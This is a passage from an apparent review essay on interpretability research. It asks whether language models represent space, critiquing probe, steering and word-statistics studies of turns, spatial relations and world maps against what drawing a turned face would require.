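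They conclude that the model works out the heading and then fails to connect it with the right object. That may be so, but their probes couldn't reliably decode the heading, so some wrong answers could come from a wrong heading. Path patching doesn't settle this, because it holds the other attention heads fixed and so can miss an early head that computes the heading and passes it to later ones. The researchers also didn't alter the heading code itself. A direct test would replace the code for 0° with the code for 90° and check whether the answer changes from the plate to the wardrobe.

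### Arithmetic with four values

A model could score perfectly on VRUBench without representing a three-dimensional scene. If the four headings are numbered from 0 to 3, the example becomes 0 − 1 + 2 − 4 − 1 = −4. Four quarter turns make a full circle, so the heading is 0 again, and the model only has to retrieve the object paired with 0. The same arithmetic would track whose turn it is in a rota of four people. In one reasoning sample printed by Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B does almost exactly this, adding 180 degrees for a right turn and subtracting 180 for a left.

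The task also leaves out the difficulties of representing a turned head. Only the viewer turns, and each object is just a name, so a wardrobe never appears from the side and no part of it hides another. Every turn is a multiple of 90 degrees, which ensures that neighbouring views don't overlap. Four separate pictures would therefore cover every case, as in Zhou and colleagues' drawings of rooms.

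Models can still struggle to convert between fixed directions and a viewer's left and right. *SpatialText* (2026) reports that they handle directions such as north and south well but left and right poorly. In *Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026), models start navigation problems with the correct layout, in which someone facing along the y-axis has the x-axis on their right, but fail to maintain it as the instructions continue. Errors like these could lead a model to place the mark on the wrong cheek of a turned head even if it represented the head's shape well.

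Yang and colleagues also retrained 32 of the important heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B on similar text puzzles, which raised its VRUBench score from 48.7 to 78.7 per cent. Its score on questions about viewpoint in pictures rose only from 44.8 to 48.4 per cent. On a separate set of questions about rotated faces, the model with 32 retrained heads scored 43.6 per cent and a fully retrained version scored 31.9 per cent. The results don't include the original model's score on these questions, so they provide no evidence that practice with quarter turns in text improves a model's understanding of faces.

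### Above, below and behind

To represent a face, a model has to put the nose in front of the cheeks and the eyes above the mouth, so a code for where objects are is closer to what it needs. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for such a code in Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. The study used 61 objects in template sentences that placed one object above, below, to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind another.

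Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly. But each sentence states the relation outright, so a probe could succeed by detecting a word such as "above" even if the model had no representation of space. It would be better evidence of spatial structure if opposite relations pointed in opposite directions, 180 degrees apart. In the full activations, "in front" and "behind" were only 83 to 86 degrees apart, nearly at right angles. The opposites became clear only after the researchers reduced the activations to three dimensions, which discards much of the information that doesn't fit a three-dimensional picture.

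The study then tested whether the model used this code. The researchers added one of the directions to the activations at the last position in the text and checked whether the model produced the matching word. They ran 100 trials for each relation:

| Direction added | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

The overall success rate was 74.3 per cent, so the edits affect the output. But a code for the word "above" would give the same result as a code for a higher position, because the test only checks which word comes next. A stronger test would check whether an edit also changes the other spatial relations that follow from it. Suppose the text puts a lamp below a shelf and the shelf above a table. If an edit moves the lamp above the shelf, the model's output should also place the lamp above the table.

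Depth, the one axis that a flat front view leaves out, was the weakest of the three. The study didn't examine rotation or distance, and a model would need both to draw the toy head from the side.

### A map and a globe

The best-known evidence of position codes in language models concerns real places. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through the Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations at the end of each name. On places not used to train the probes, the R² was between 0.88 and 0.91, and the plotted predictions formed a recognisable map of the world.

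On a flat map, however, neighbouring places on either side of the 180° line end up at opposite edges. A blog post, *There is a globe in your LLM*, therefore repeated the experiment with each place as a point in three dimensions. With the Earth's radius as 1, the coordinates are

x = cos(latitude) × cos(longitude)

y = cos(latitude) × sin(longitude)

z = sin(latitude)

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the probe's predictions for new places were off by an average of 535 miles, measured straight through the Earth. The post left out about 7,000 places whose country the model couldn't name, which probably made the predictions more accurate.

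A probe may recover a globe from a network's activations even if the network doesn't contain one. Gurnee and Tegmark raised the main objection themselves, which is that the model may have a separate feature for each country, and the probe could learn to put every place at the centre of its country. All the geometry would then come from the probe's training data. A probe could use the same features to produce a globe as easily as a map. It could also produce a map with the countries shuffled, so comparing the real map with shuffled ones would be a useful control.

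Gurnee and Tegmark tested the objection by leaving out one country at a time when training the probe. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, on a scale where guessing would give 0.5. The left-out countries tended to appear in the right direction from the centre of the data but in the wrong place. Gurnee and Tegmark considered these results only weak evidence against the country explanation, because a model could also have features for larger regions.

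### How much comes from word statistics

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how much of the map is available without a language model. Barenholtz trained the same kind of probe on static word vectors, using Gurnee and Tegmark's data. These vectors are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which words tend to occur near each other. One of the sets, Wikipedia2Vec, has a vector for each Wikipedia article, so it can distinguish between places with the same name.

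| Input to the probe | R², latitude / longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe vectors, averaged over the words in the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec vector for the place | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B activations | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km |

Word statistics therefore supply much of the map. Most of Llama-2's advantage comes from putting places in the right country. Guessing that each place lies at the average position of its country would give an R² of about 0.96, higher than Llama-2's. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, every probe did worse than guessing the average position.

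The models' activations do contain some finer structure, though. Pythia and the article vectors have similar R² scores, but Pythia's typical error is half as large. After Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that a linear model could predict from the country, a new probe could still partly order the places within each country, with correlations of about 0.5. Static word vectors accounted for only part of this. Barenholtz claims that accurate probes aren't enough to establish that language models have maps, not that the models lack them.

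Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how statistics can produce such geometry. They proved that if the association between two words depends only on how far apart they are on some underlying scale, word vectors will follow sine and cosine waves along that scale. Suppose each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0.2 with the opposite season:

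| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Apart from the average shared by all four seasons, the strongest patterns in this table are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). Multiplying either pattern by the table scales it by 0.8, while the remaining pattern, (1, −1, 1, −1), is scaled by 0.2. Using the two strong patterns as coordinates puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), evenly spaced around a circle.

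Karkada and colleagues found this kind of circle for the months in both word vectors and language models. At moderate vector sizes, the circle remained even after they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because the use of many other words also varies with the time of year. A circle of viewpoint words in a language model would therefore be weak evidence that the model can turn anything. Ding's circle of camera directions came from networks that process images, so word statistics don't explain it in the same way.

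### Does the model use its map?

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) altered the location code in GPT-Neo, a small language model, and had it complete sentences with the country a city is in. Accuracy fell to nearly zero when they pushed the activations away from the city's true location, but rose by only 0.18 percentage points when they pushed them towards it. The large drop suggests that the location code matters, but the push that caused it could also have damaged other information about the city.

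Moving a city to a chosen place is a more specific test. Chen and colleagues tried to move Tokyo to Buenos Aires, then used a separate classifier to predict the country from the network's last layer. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and its neighbours fell, but not enough to change the predicted country. The network evidently passes on some of the altered information, but the result fits a code for broad regions as well as one for coordinates.

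Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons in Llama-2 that respond to location. Disabling one of them made the model worse at predicting the word "Europe" in sentences about volcanoes and old cities, and disabling another affected descriptions of climate. This shows that the model uses some geographical information, but knowing the region would be enough for these sentences. In another experiment, they set a neuron to chosen values and the model's answer changed accordingly, but that neuron responds to time, not location.

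### From positions to the shape of a face

The globe probe gives a list of points in the Earth's own coordinates, much like the nine coordinates of the toy head. To count as a three-dimensional representation of the Earth, those points would also have to produce the right view when the viewpoint changes. For an observer far above the equator, with the Earth's radius as 1, New York and Tokyo should appear at these horizontal positions:

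| Observer's longitude | New York | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.73 | hidden |
| 90° east | hidden | 0.62 |

None of the globe or map experiments tests whether a network can make this change. The cities can keep the same positions in every task, so a fixed code for each city is enough.

To represent faces, a model also needs a code that works for new shapes. It can learn each city's position from thousands of texts because they all describe the same Earth. To draw an unfamiliar head, however, it has to work out the positions of the nose, eyes and ears from a description or a front view, keep the distances between them fixed, and move them together when the head turns.
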